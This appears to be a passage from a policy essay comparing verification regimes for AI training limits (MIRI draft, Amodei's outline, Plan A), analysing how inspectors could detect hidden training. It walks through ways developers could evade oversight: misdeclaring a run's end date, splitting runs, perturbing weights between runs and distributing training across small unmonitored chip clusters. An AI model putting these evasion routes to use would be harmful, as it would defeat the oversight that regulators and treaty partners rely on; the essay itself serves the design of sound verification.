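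Outsiders have found one independent way to check which chips trained a model, and it works after the developer releases the model's weights. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes how the nonprofit Unemployment Labs studied six Chinese models. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. The researchers recovered traces of these numbers and matched them to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. For 24 other models, the results always matched what the developers had announced.

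The method identifies a type of chip but not its owner or location. A developer who knew about the method could evade it by generating the starting numbers on a permitted chip. It also cannot be used on a model whose weights stay secret. For a treaty, it would be most useful as a low-effort way to catch false declarations about released models.

### One training run under two sets of rules

Suppose a company plans a training run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses the whole example site for two weeks. The company declares this run and says that all its chips will serve customers for the other 16 days of the month. It secretly uses half of them during those 16 days to continue training the same model, which adds 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

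The MIRI draft would stop the company at the application stage because the declared run is 48 times the limit. A law based on Amodei's outline would let the company begin training after a risk assessment, and sensitive details would go to the regulator or embedded evaluators. The regulator could block the run if the risk seemed unacceptable. Otherwise, evaluators would watch the company's precautions while the model trained, and after two weeks the company would give licensed testers what it described as the finished model.

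The testers would be examining an early version. If it passed, the company could start its waiting period on the day it claimed to have finished, 16 days before training really ended. That gap is longer than Anthropic's entire 14-day trial period. An evaluator might discover the deception from job logs or a conversation with an engineer, but no rule in the outline would require the company to explain what each chip did in the second half of the month. The test results, the completed waiting period and perhaps a public release would all be based on a false end date.

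Under Plan A, the inspectors would already have a register of the site's 100,000 chips. The company would enter a run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the public database and have to prove that it was running the declared code. Taps and replay could be used to check this, and the company would pass every check because the declared part of the run was genuine.

The site can perform about 10.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. At the end of the month, inspectors could confirm 4.8 × 10²⁵ of training and 2.8 × 10²⁵ of inference, which would leave 2.8 × 10²⁵, or 27% of capacity, unexplained. The company might say that half its chips had been idle, but a trustworthy power meter would show otherwise, and either government could halt the chips while inspectors investigated. To close the case, the company would have to correct the public entry and commit to a hash of the true final weights. Any later training from those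 weights would then count towards the same total.

This comparison favours Plan A partly because it assumes equipment that nobody has run at this scale. Without that equipment, the public entry would be another unchecked report. Amodei's outline needs less new technology, and an agency could add a requirement to account for every chip-hour. Evaluators already working inside AI companies could start checking those accounts before the taps were ready.

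### Ageing thresholds and split runs

Better algorithms make any compute threshold weaker. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. It would then fall below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any monitoring, and 16 chips could train it in 18 days. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

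Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition could lower the thresholds, but accept that this would not work indefinitely. If the 16-chip limit also fell threefold each year, it would be about two chips after two years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they consider monitoring everyone's computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore want to ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient, and to verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Still, a new algorithm can exist in one person's notes, so this part of the agreement would be harder to verify than the part about chips.

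The AI Futures Project also wants to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Under its plan, most progress would come from additional chips, because a covert project can copy an idea much more easily than it can acquire a data centre. Compute would then be a better measure of progress while the policy works. But a project that found a much better algorithm could run it on far more hardware than the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

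Rules could also set thresholds by what models can do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest thresholds for how far AI has automated its own development. Companies that pass one would move resources to less risky work. Such a threshold would not go out of date when training became cheaper. However, someone has to test the model to know whether it has reached the threshold, and by then the training run has already happened. With a compute threshold, inspectors can be brought in before the run.

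A developer can also split a large run into smaller ones. The run in the example above could become 49 runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. SB 53 addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. Inspectors can enforce such a rule if every declared run comes with hashes of its initial and final weights. If the hash of one run's initial weights matches the hash of another's final weights, the first run continues the second. A host could evade this check by changing a few weights slightly between runs, so any run declared as new would also have to start from verifiably random weights.

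A training run is harder to detect if the host splits it between places. The MIRI draft leaves groups of 16 chips unmonitored. Nineteen such groups, costing about $9.5 million at 2025 prices, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days if they used a training method that needs little communication. Each group would look lawful by itself. The coalition would have to discover that they were working together, probably from an informant or from their internet traffic. A larger forbidden run would be harder to keep secret because it would take many more groups and people.

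### Leaks, surveillance and refusal

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI verification to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed intrusive inspections.

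A rule requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a threshold would create the same conflict between assurance and secrecy, according to the article. Better AI could worsen the conflict because inspectors could use it both to find violations and to work out unrelated secrets from the same data. In either country, opponents of an agreement could then use any remaining doubt about compliance to demand even deeper inspections.

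Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their proposal, but accept them because they think unrestrained competition is more dangerous. Under Plan A, most research is published, so there is less to leak. This removes the strongest reason for a company to keep inspectors away from its training code, but it also gives that code to anyone running a covert project. The AI Futures Project therefore relies even more on keeping chips out of such projects.

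Some critics say that registering chips and inspecting their owners would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Drug factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and record sales, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The blog's author contributed some of Plan A's text, according to its post *Introducing Plan A*. The comparison works well for the register but is less convincing for the remote halt, because foreign governments cannot remotely close American pharmacies.

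A state may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China together could attract most other countries by offering security and access to AI, and pressure the rest with sanctions. Plan A tries to deter each side from leaving the deal by placing its newest data centres where the other side could destroy them, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Neither proposal explains how to persuade both leading powers to join in the first place. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they might accept monitoring if each feared surprise more than it valued secrecy, but that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to.

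Amodei's outline could start without China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centres. That would give American companies more time to be careful. But if the lead grew large enough to look permanent, the American government might lose interest in the mutual inspections that a later agreement with China would require.

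*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let data centres resume permitted work under the treaty, making compliance less costly and the treaty easier for governments to sign.
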